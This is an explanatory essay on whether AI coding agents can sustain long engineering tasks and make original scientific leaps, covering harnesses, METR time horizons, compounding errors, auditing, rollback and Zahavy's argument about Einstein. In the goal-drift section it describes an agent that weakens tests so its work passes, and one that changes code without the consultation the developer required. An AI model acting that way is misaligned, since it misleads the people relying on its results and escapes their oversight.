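# Can AI agents do long engineering projects and make research leaps without human judgement?

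## Coding agents, long tasks and the two doubts about them

A coding agent is a program that works on other software by running a large language model in a loop. The model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, proposes an action such as opening a file or running a test. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. The user sets a goal in plain language and can, in principle, leave the agent unattended until the work is done. People now use the same design for data analysis, machine-learning research and mathematics.

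Agents now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and in 2026 they solved famous open problems in mathematics. Many people who work with them still doubt that they can take over whole projects. One doubt is about length, because agents may lose track of what they are doing when a task has many steps and each depends on earlier ones. The other is about originality, because agents may only extend what people already know and never come up with a new explanation.

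### One bug fix, from request to final message

*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of 2026 lecture slides from UT Austin, includes an example small enough to trace through the agent's whole loop. A search program crashes whenever someone submits an empty search. The developer starts the agent in the project's folder and asks it to make empty searches print no results and end normally, keep other searches working as before, and check with the developer before changing how people call the program.

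The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns this request into a prompt, the full text that the model receives. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt includes standing instructions, the available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model can respond with a tool request or a message to the user. Here it would begin by requesting a search of the project for the code that handles empty queries. The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness checks the request against the permissions, has the operating system run it and adds the output to the prompt.

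Once the prompt contains the right file, the model requests an edit and then a test run. Suppose two tests fail and fourteen pass. The harness adds that result and the error messages to the prompt. The model can then use the errors to request a corrected edit, another test run, and then the project's full test suite. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool.

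An agent can satisfy that stopping rule without having fixed the bug. The UT Austin slides describe an experiment by LangChain, a company that makes agent software, whose standard agent tended to write a solution, reread its code, decide it was fine and stop. LangChain kept the same model but rebuilt the harness so that the agent had to run a check before finishing, and made a few smaller changes. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of 89 tasks done through typed commands, rose from 52.8 to 66.5 out of 100.

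*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a similar effect when the model could hold little text at once. One model attempted 169 bug-fixing tasks with room for only 20,480 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. It solved 43 tasks under a plain harness setting that kept the whole history in view and ended the run when the space filled up. It solved 72 under a setting that shortened old tool outputs and stepped in when the model repeated a failing command. A test score therefore reflects the harness as well as the model. With about thirteen times as much room, the gap nearly vanished, so most of the benefit probably came from relieving the shortage.

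Lewis's experiment depends on a distinction between the record of a run, called the trajectory, and the part of it that the model can use. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) writes the trajectory as τ = (s₁, …, s_T), where each step s consists of a thought, an action and an observation. In the bug fix, one step might be the thought that the code assumes at least one search word, the resulting edit, and the confirmation that the file has changed. The context is the text the model can use at one moment, and the context window is its maximum size. An agent can make hundreds of tool requests for a single user message and fill the window, so Codex, as Bolin explains, replaces the conversation with a shorter stand-in once it passes a set length. Anything the stand-in leaves out remains in the trajectory, but the model can no longer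 use it.

The human types little but makes consequential decisions. In the UT Austin slides, the human chooses the task and the signs of success, approves the plan, sets the permissions, and accepts or rejects the result. In mid-2025 the programmer Simon Willison went much further, writing that the expert who reviewed an agent's work almost always found it unsatisfactory and had to prompt again: "Without the skilled individual, the 'agent' is useless."

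### What makes a task long

Fixing the empty-search bug is a short task, and the simplest way to compare it with larger ones is to count steps. In the trajectories that Rahman and colleagues collected, agents took 28 steps on average when working on reported bugs in real software projects and 33 on command-line tasks, and some runs reached 200.

A long-horizon task has many steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a thousand mathematics problems that take an hour each. A thousand people could do them side by side, so METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

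We can also measure this burden in tokens. Codex sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request contains about 100,000, and the hundred requests together contain about five million. Providers can reuse much of the earlier computation, which cuts the cost, but the text still takes up space in the model's context window.

The most widely quoted measure is hours of skilled human work. METR proposed it in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which put the best models of that time at around 110 minutes. METR pays professionals to do each task, records how long the successful ones take, and has the agent attempt the same task several times. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. Such a curve can take the form

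p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon: the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Take an agent with a horizon of four hours and β equal to 1. The formula gives it an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore one hour, a quarter of the headline figure.

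The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a capable newcomer to the project, who needs longer than a colleague who knows the code. People often misread it as the time an agent can run unattended, but agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

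How long a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for agents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take thirty. A rise in horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR (2026) noted in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

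### Deduction, induction and abduction

The doubt about originality needs a different vocabulary, which comes from the philosophy of science. A household fuse is enough to explain it.

Deduction is deriving what must follow from given premises. If the fuse blows whenever the kettle and the heater run together, and both are running now, the fuse will blow. The conclusion is as certain as the premises. Induction is inferring a general rule from many cases. A family whose fuse has blown all twelve times both appliances were on, and at no other time, concludes that the combination always blows it, but the thirteenth time could prove them wrong. Abduction is proposing a cause or rule that would explain a surprising observation. Someone comes home to a dark kitchen in an otherwise lit house and supposes that a guest used the kettle and the heater at once. A broken lamp would also explain the darkness,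 so the guess needs checking.

Abduction ranges from the routine to the very rare. The person in the dark kitchen picks from causes they already know. It would be a much rarer step for someone who had never heard of electricity to propose that wires carry something invisible, and that a thin wire can carry only a limited amount of it. That idea isn't in the family's list of twelve occasions, and they couldn't get it by counting, however many occasions they recorded.

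Debugging involves a lot of the routine kind. In another of UT Austin's examples, a search page shows version 41 of a record when version 42 is current. The guess is that the page draws on a cache, a store of earlier answers. The deduction is that a search that bypasses the cache should return version 42, and it does. The slides are right that the guess has survived a test but remains unproved. An agent that can run commands can do all of this by itself. The doubt about originality is about the rare kind, in which the explanation needs an idea that nobody has yet supplied.

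### Present weakness and permanent limit

Either doubt could be right while the other is wrong. An agent might move a bank's software to a new system over six months without a serious mistake, yet never produce an idea that wasn't in its training texts. Another might propose a new physical principle in a single answer but be unable to manage a week of experiments.

Each doubt also has a weaker and a stronger form. On length, the weaker form is that current agents do badly, and there is good evidence for it. Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 agent runs and found that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The stronger form is that errors in systems of this kind must always build up faster than the systems can repair them. The 30.5% figure doesn't establish this, partly because recovery varied with the setting. Agents working on software recovered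 more often because failing tests exposed mistakes they had not noticed. On originality, the weaker form is that current agents rarely produce worthwhile new explanations. The researcher Tom Zahavy has defended something closer to the stronger form, arguing that language models cannot "jump" from experience to new basic assumptions.

A single clear success would refute the claim that agents can never do this work, but not the claim that they do it badly, because an agent may succeed once and fail nine times. A long run of failures supports the claim that they do it badly, but it supports "never" only if there is also a reason why better training or a better harness would not help. Much also depends on which systems the claim covers. A limit on a language model working alone does not necessarily apply to an agent that can run experiments, since the results give it information the model did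 not have.

### Agents in December 2026, and the evidence about them

Agents are currently strongest where software can check the result and weaker where a person has to judge it. METR's latest survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the earlier set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. OpenAI's figures for its own research are just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on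 the software that runs trained models.

Evidence on the two doubts comes from theory, controlled tests, records of real use, and the reports of people who work with agents. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, for instance about how errors multiply. Only theory could show that a limit is permanent, but its conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Controlled tests can identify causes, because they give different agents the same tasks or, as Lewis did, change one thing at a time. However, they favour well-defined tasks. METR's main tasks, for example, come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole result.

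Records of real use include the untidy work, and they can show much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general index of capability, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact ratios. Records of real use are also limited because users decide which jobs to hand over and often step in halfway, and companies decide what outsiders may see. METR's evaluators had access to internal evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative.

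Reports and surveys can capture what logs miss, such as the plan an engineer rejected before the agent started. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports researchers' views alongside counts of code and experiments. But people misjudge how much a tool helps them, and their opinions quickly go out of date. Willison's remark about useless agents, for example, is from 2025 and describes tools that newer models have replaced.

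## Why small errors add up in long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If errors occur independently, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting one step right. That gives about 75% for a 28-step bug fix, 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500.

The same formula can tell us how many steps an agent can manage at a chosen success rate s. Write H for that number and set p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

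H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

When the chance p of getting each step right is close to 1, the task length H that an agent can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles H. A rise in p from 99% to 99.5% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it raises H from 69 steps to 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. The AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a gloomier lesson from similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed."

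The formula doesn't account for errors the agent fixes. If the agent catches and fixes a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm, the effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, it falls from 1% to 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. If the agent catches only half its errors, success rises to about 61%. Long tasks are therefore not bound to fail, but success depends on how often agents notice and fix their mistakes, which has to be measured.

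### From steps to hours

Steps are an awkward unit, because one command can do as much work as fifty others. At Oxford, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counted human working time instead. He proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and it also describes radioactive decay. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of success on a task of t hours is

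S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete half of its 16-hour tasks. Each further 16 hours halves the chance of success, so it would complete a quarter of its 32-hour tasks and an eighth of its 48-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is 16 hours multiplied by ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), which is 0.32, or about 5 hours. At 99% the multiplier is 0.0145, so someone who can accept only one failure in a hundred could give the agent tasks of up to about 14 minutes, even though its headline horizon is two working days.

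Ord found that this rule fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. But the rule depends on strong assumptions: every part of the task must succeed, an hour of one task is as risky as an hour of another, and the agent does not recover from mistakes. People clearly don't follow the rule. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took twelve hours. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded at less than 1% of the twelve-hour tasks.

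In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis for agents too, after a reanalysis of METR's data fitted the more flexible Weibull curve, S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k). A constant hazard corresponds to k = 1, and a lower k means that success falls more slowly on long tasks and faster on short ones. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports k values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon, a k of 0.6 raises success on 32-hour tasks from 25% to 35%, but it cuts the 99% horizon from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. The data include too few failures on very easy tasks to show which curve is right, so none of these figures is dependable for work that needs 99% reliability.

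The data mix easy and hard tasks, so they don't support the suggestion in Ord's title that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. If an agent attempts 50 hard tasks with a 50% risk of failure each hour and 50 easy ones with a 10% risk, 30 of the 100 attempts fail in the first hour. Most of the attempts left are on easy tasks, so only 24% of them fail in the second hour, and 19% of those still running fail in the third. The overall failure rate falls although the risk on each task never changes. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of METR's type can never rule out a risk that rises within each task.

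Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Two small open models worked through chains of arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. One model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of this drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao restarted the model at step 25 with the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. These were arithmetic exercises without tools, so the effect may be larger or smaller in software work. They do show that p can depend on the length of the task, which the simple formula rules out.

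### Errors that lead to more errors

The chance of getting a step right can also depend on earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model in that test fell below 50% success within 15 turns.

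To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns, inserting wrong totals at rates they chose, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the record had no errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy dropped further as they inserted more errors. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, in which models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of mistakes may be another mistake. Larger models were less affected by length but were still affected by their own errors.

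Self-conditioning didn't affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Since many current agents use models that reason first, self-conditioning in this form is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2025. Removing old turns from the context also helped the models that didn't reason first, but only because the task was to keep a running total, which needs only the latest total. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers didn't solve the problem, because the checks filled the context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

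Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In one failure, an agent in a simulated online shop kept rewording the same fruitless search. These percentages are rough because it is often unclear which step of a failed run was the mistake.

### Lost state and drifting goals

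An agent can fail a long task even when each step looks reasonable at the time. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task state as the information that must carry over between steps: the requirements, the actions already completed, the files produced and the facts discovered. State loss occurs when some of this information drops out of the context or gets buried in it. In the empty-search bug fix, the developer wanted to be consulted before any change to how people call the program. If the harness shortens the conversation and leaves out that request, the agent may write technically correct code that makes such a change without consulting the developer.

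In goal drift, which is slower, the agent replaces its original aim with a more immediate one, often because an early error shaped its later choices. An agent that set out to make searches reliable might end up working only to pass the tests, and then weaken the tests. The pⁿ formula doesn't capture either problem, because one forgotten requirement can make every later step useless.

These failures become more prominent as tasks grow. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way and collected more than 3,100 agent runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Planning errors and memory failures, such as forgotten constraints, came to dominate in the longer versions. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an agent noted that a window in a network-analysis program had stopped responding, then went back to it for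 more than 400 steps. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, also found that agents on another set of long tasks often failed to sustain progress or to verify that they had finished.

### Splitting the work into small checked steps

One remedy is to make each step so small that software can correct errors before they spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one error per thousand moves would have essentially no chance of completing the puzzle without error correction.

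Their system made a fresh call to a model for every move. The call contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The software discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted, since the researchers had found that such answers often came from confused reasoning. It then kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the chance that the correct move wins is

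1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If the model has a 99% chance of getting each move right, a lead of three votes gives it about a 34% chance of getting all the moves right, and a lead of four gives it a 99% chance. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost for n steps grows as n × ln(n), only a little faster than the number of steps. In the run, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, needed a lead of three votes and made every move correctly.

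This result refutes the claim that any system built from language models must break down after enough steps, but it covers only a particular kind of task. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. The right answer also had to be the most likely one at each step, because voting would otherwise favor a wrong answer. Errors had to be mostly unrelated, so that repeated calls did not all make the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong in both of two runs, but one step of the full puzzle still took 18 rounds of voting.

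Sinha and colleagues also found that voting only marginally improved their models' running totals. One likely reason is that their models voted after seeing the whole conversation, while each call in the Hanoi system contained only the current position. Voting suits work such as converting thousands of records to a new format or making the same mechanical change throughout a large program. It works poorly for design because two good designs rarely match closely enough to count as votes for the same answer.

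### Auditing progress and rolling back

Many projects don't divide so neatly, but software can still inspect what an agent has produced. Ma and colleagues split the work among three roles. A manager keeps a written record of the task state and sets the next piece of work and the conditions for accepting it. An executor does that piece, starting with a fresh context. An auditor, which can inspect the files and programs but not change them, then checks the result against those conditions. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor has found evidence for it, whatever the executor reports.

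With the same Qwen model in all three roles, this arrangement raised the share of tasks completed from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine typed commands with work on screen, but it used 2.3 times as many tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it raised the share from 69.7% to 77.2% and used 24% fewer tokens. One task was to restyle a document's headings through a word processor's menus. An ordinary agent edited the underlying file instead, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. In the audited version, the agent used the menus and the auditor checked the stored style of all 15 headings.

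Auditing raises the share of errors caught, so it works best where a mistake leaves visible evidence, such as a missing file, a failing test or a wrong setting. It helped less on short analytical tasks, where the hard part was solving one step. An auditor built on the same model as the executor may also misread a requirement in the same way.

An agent that catches an error can't always repair it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and working files together after each decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note on what it has learned. The system restores the files and context to that point and adds the note.

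In one case, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately damaged ones that had to stay unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid images. An agent that could only continue from that point tried to recreate the damaged files but couldn't reproduce the originals. One that restarted from scratch recovered the files but lost its repairs to the library, and never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. An agent with rollback returned to the point just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and finished the task.

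Across 82 engineering tasks, restoring both the files and the context after a failed attempt raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring only the files, which left the failed attempt in the context, raised it to just 65.9%. This suggests that a record of failure can still impair a much newer model than those Sinha and colleagues tested. Restoring only the context lowered the success rate to 43.9%.

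Rollback therefore works inside a folder or a test environment, where software can restore everything the agent has changed. It can't recall an email, reverse a payment or undo a change to someone else's server. The agents in this test also had an automatic checker, which many real projects lack. After each submission, it described the first requirement they had failed to meet.

### When no program can check the result

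A program can confirm that a report contains the charts its readers asked for, but it usually can't confirm that the report's conclusion is sound. How often errors in the conclusion get fixed then depends on the agent's own judgement or a person's.

Occasional human review can make an agent much more likely to complete a long task correctly. Without review, the agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete a 100-step task correctly 37% of the time. Suppose a person checks the work after every 20 steps and sends the agent back to the last approved point if anything is wrong. Each 20-step stretch succeeds 82% of the time, so a reviewer who misses nothing would get a correct result after about 122 steps on average. A reviewer who overlooks one faulty stretch in ten would still get a correct result about 90% of the time.

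This calculation assumes that a fault is visible at the next review. A poor choice of database structure may look fine at step 20 and cause trouble only at step 2,000, when going back would throw away most of the work. Repeated votes may not help, since copies of the same model can all favour the same poor choice. Someone has to recognise the problem early, sometimes from unwritten knowledge of the project.

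## The argument that language models cannot jump, and the replies

Audits and rollback help an agent carry out a plan, but they can't supply an idea the agent never had. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind makes a much-discussed argument that language models will never have ideas of the rarest kind. He claims that a modern model with all the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

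Zahavy released the paper in January 2026, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted it as a position paper. The conference listing, *Position: LLMs can't jump*, has the same abstract as the January version, and later papers still cite Zahavy as the only author. The paper calls models "structurally incapable" of the jump, but Zahavy has since written more cautiously on social media that language models will go on making discoveries and that he may be wrong about the limit.

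### From experience to axioms

In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew discovery as a loop. It starts from sense experience, E. An arrow leads from E up to A, the axioms or basic assumptions of a theory. Logic then leads from A to particular statements, S, which scientists compare with experience. Einstein thought that no logical path led from E to A, and Zahavy calls that arrow the jump. His argument runs as follows:

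1. Inventing a theory like general relativity requires new axioms.
2. Induction could not have produced Einstein's axioms, because existing theory already fitted the data almost perfectly.
3. Deduction could not have produced them, because deduction needs axioms to start from.
4. Einstein therefore reached them by abduction. More exactly, he used manipulative abduction, in which a thinker finds a hypothesis by acting on a real or imagined situation.
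5. In Einstein's case this depended on physical sensation, which language models lack.
6. A language model therefore cannot produce such axioms, however good it is at induction and deduction.

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can do routine abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease, but denies that they can invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

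### Why general relativity is the test case

Zahavy chose general relativity because physicists had little need for it. Newton's theory gives every object two masses. Inertial mass is its resistance to being pushed, and gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. The two are equal, which is why a heavy stone and a light one fall at the same rate. Newton had confirmed that they are equal to one part in a thousand, and by Einstein's time the physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed it to about one part in a billion.

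The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, which turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers attributed this to a hidden planet, which they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess because they had found Neptune by investigating a similar discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus. Observations of starlight bending near the Sun confirmed Einstein's theory in 1919, four years after he completed the equations. Zahavy infers that an AI built to reduce errors would have had almost no errors to reduce, and might well have accepted Vulcan as the explanation.

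The history is a little more complicated. In December 1907, at the start of the work, Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit. He also faced a theoretical conflict. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while the newer theory of electricity and magnetism describes fields whose effects take time to spread. Zahavy agrees that this conflict prompted Einstein's work, and thinks an AI searching the scientific literature could plausibly have flagged such a contradiction, much as it might flag a bug in a program.

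### Compression and the missing error

Zahavy's claim about induction is aimed at a theory of creativity that he associates with the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. In this theory, discovery is compression: a scientist looks for the shortest description of the observations. A standard way to score a hypothesis H against data D is to add two lengths,

L(H) + L(D | H).

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of the data that the hypothesis leaves unexplained. A good theory increases L(H) a little and reduces L(D | H) a lot.

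Compression would have found part of what Einstein used, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Suppose a table lists both masses for 20 materials to nine digits. Each nine-digit number takes up about 30 bits, so a rule that the two masses are always equal makes the second column unnecessary and saves about 600 bits. But the rule saves the same amount whether the equality is a coincidence, as it was for Newton, or a sign that gravity and acceleration are one phenomenon. Zahavy is right that this kind of data could not have shown which reading was correct.

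He also considers the reply that Einstein was compressing theories instead of data, by replacing separate accounts of inertia and gravity with one. He answers that the simplicity appeared only at the end. First Einstein took on the mathematics of curved space, abandoned several sets of equations, and in 1913 published ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning. A program that accepted only immediate improvements would have stopped long before that and proposed an extra planet to explain Mercury's orbit.

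This objection is strong against a search that keeps a change only if it helps immediately, but much weaker against one that can keep developing a half-working theory for a long time before judging it, as Einstein did with general relativity from 1907 to 1915. For an agent, that would be a long-horizon task with few automatic checks, so an apparent limit on originality may partly be a limit on how long a task agents can complete.

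The claim about missing error also fails to distinguish training from use. During training, software measures the loss, which is how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce it. If there is no loss, the weights do not change. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and the model answers without any loss to reduce. It will still look for contradictions in physics if someone asks it to. Even in training, the loss measures how well the model predicts text, including text in which physicists disagree, so an excellent theory of planetary motion would not bring it near zero.

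So a working model can still have a reason to search despite a low training loss, but a person may have to supply it. If nearly all the model's training texts treated Newton's theory as settled, it would probably not question the theory unprompted. Training by trial and error has a related problem, because it needs a score, and in 1907 nobody could have scored a new theory of gravity by experiment.

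Zahavy also cites Vafa and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models can fit their data and still learn a flawed picture of whatever produced it. This is a good reason not to mistake accurate prediction for understanding, but it doesn't show whether a model could write down a better hypothesis when asked. Some of his other evidence is out of date. He cites two 2024 papers on models' trouble with basic arithmetic, but by late 2026 AI was proving famous conjectures.

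### What deduction can and cannot supply

Zahavy thinks that deduction can't produce the axioms, but that models could do a lot once they had them. For example, a modern model given the physical assumptions that Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity and then calculate the orbit of Mercury.

Zahavy suggests that an AI could find a faulty assumption by trying out different subsets of a theory's assumptions. This might have saved Einstein two years. In 1913 his collaborator, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, came very close to the right equations for gravity. He and Einstein rejected them because they did not seem to reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. The two men had made a wrong assumption about unchanging gravitational fields, and they did not correct it until 1915.

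The logical point about axioms is correct but weaker than it looks, since an axiom of one theory can be a theorem of another. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin that uses this fact. Decades after Einstein, the physicist Richard Feynman reached Einstein's field equations by starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. He supposed that a massless particle carries gravity and deduced most of the rest. The equations therefore don't depend on Einstein's way of finding them. But Feynman's route is poor evidence that a machine could have found them first, because quantum field theory did not exist in 1907 and Feynman knew the answer he was trying to reach.

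A system can also combine the kinds of inference that Zahavy separates. It can guess axioms, deduce their consequences, compare them with what is known, and guess again. This works only if the guesses are good. Zahavy lists seven principles that Einstein had assembled by 1913, including the equivalence of gravity and acceleration and the requirement to agree with Newton where gravity is weak. There are about 16 billion ways to choose seven principles from a list of a hundred, and the right ones might not be on the list. Einstein must have had some way to discard nearly all the alternatives without working through them. Zahavy believes Einstein used his physical sense of what falling and weight feel like.

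### The falling observer

In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling off a roof would feel no gravity. Anything the person let go of would fall alongside and seem to float. He also pictured the reverse case, a physicist in a closed box that accelerates steadily upwards in deep space. When the physicist releases a heavy object and a light one, the floor comes up and meets both at the same moment, as if they had fallen on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same thing within a small enough region, which is known as the equivalence principle.

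Zahavy treats this as a clear case of what the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani calls manipulative abduction. Einstein imagined an observation and then explained it. AI systems already do something like the first step when they practise on invented variations of a chess position or a mathematics problem, but those variations obey fixed rules. Zahavy argues that Einstein went outside the rules by drawing on his memory of how weight feels, when physics had no words for what he had in mind. Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. He compares a language model to a person who arranges Chinese characters by following a rulebook without understanding any of them.

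A little algebra makes the role of the body look smaller. In Newton's theory, an object with gravitational mass m_g and inertial mass m_i falls with acceleration (m_g/m_i)g, where g is the strength of gravity. An observer who is falling with acceleration g therefore sees the object accelerate at

(m_g/m_i)g − g = (m_g/m_i − 1)g,

which is zero when the two masses are equal. Newton's equations already imply the floating objects, and a system that handles only symbols can derive them. Words were available too. That a man falling from a roof does not feel his own weight is an ordinary sentence, and Einstein could have written it down in 1907 without any new vocabulary.

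Einstein chose to extend the principle from falling objects to all of physics, including light. A beam of light crossing an accelerating box would appear to curve towards the floor, so gravity must bend light as well. Across a room three metres wide on Earth, the beam drops by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which is less than the width of a proton and far too small for anyone to feel. Bodily experience may have drawn Einstein's attention to falling, and perhaps made the idea seem natural, but he could not have learned from it that light behaves in the same way.

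### A body now, or only in the past

In *Abduction Without a Body*, Farmer (2026) accepts that science depends historically on people with bodies but denies that every discovery needs a body at the time. If a thinker has to be in physical contact with the world during the discovery itself, a text-only model can't make one. But if the concepts only need to have come from people with bodies, language models meet the requirement, because they learn from the texts and diagrams those people produced.

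Farmer gives several reasons why a body is still useful: it lets the world correct our mistakes, connects words to things, allows us to learn causes by intervening, and gives people a shared basis for what they mean. An agent with tools already has some of these benefits. A failing test reveals its mistakes, and it can learn what a line of code does by changing that line.

Farmer proposes that a good representation can serve the purpose that Zahavy assigns to the body. The same information can be much easier to reason about in a different form. For example, a contour map shows at a glance where a hill is steepest, although the table of heights behind it contains the same facts. Scientists in unrelated fields also tend to make similar drawings when their mathematics has a similar structure, so a system that compares drawings might find connections that it would miss by searching for shared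 words.

Farmer describes one case of this from July 2026. During a technical review, someone gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion a wave leaves behind, and asked it to search the web for similar-looking images. The request didn't mention any other field. The model compared the figure's line segments, whose two ends look the same, with those in maps of how gravity distorts images of distant galaxies, and proposed that the two fields use equivalent mathematics.

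The model's check supported the proposal. Both sets of equations act on patterns on a sphere, labelled by a whole number ℓ, and multiply each pattern by (ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2), apart from a constant factor. This product is zero for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, so both sets of equations remove those patterns.

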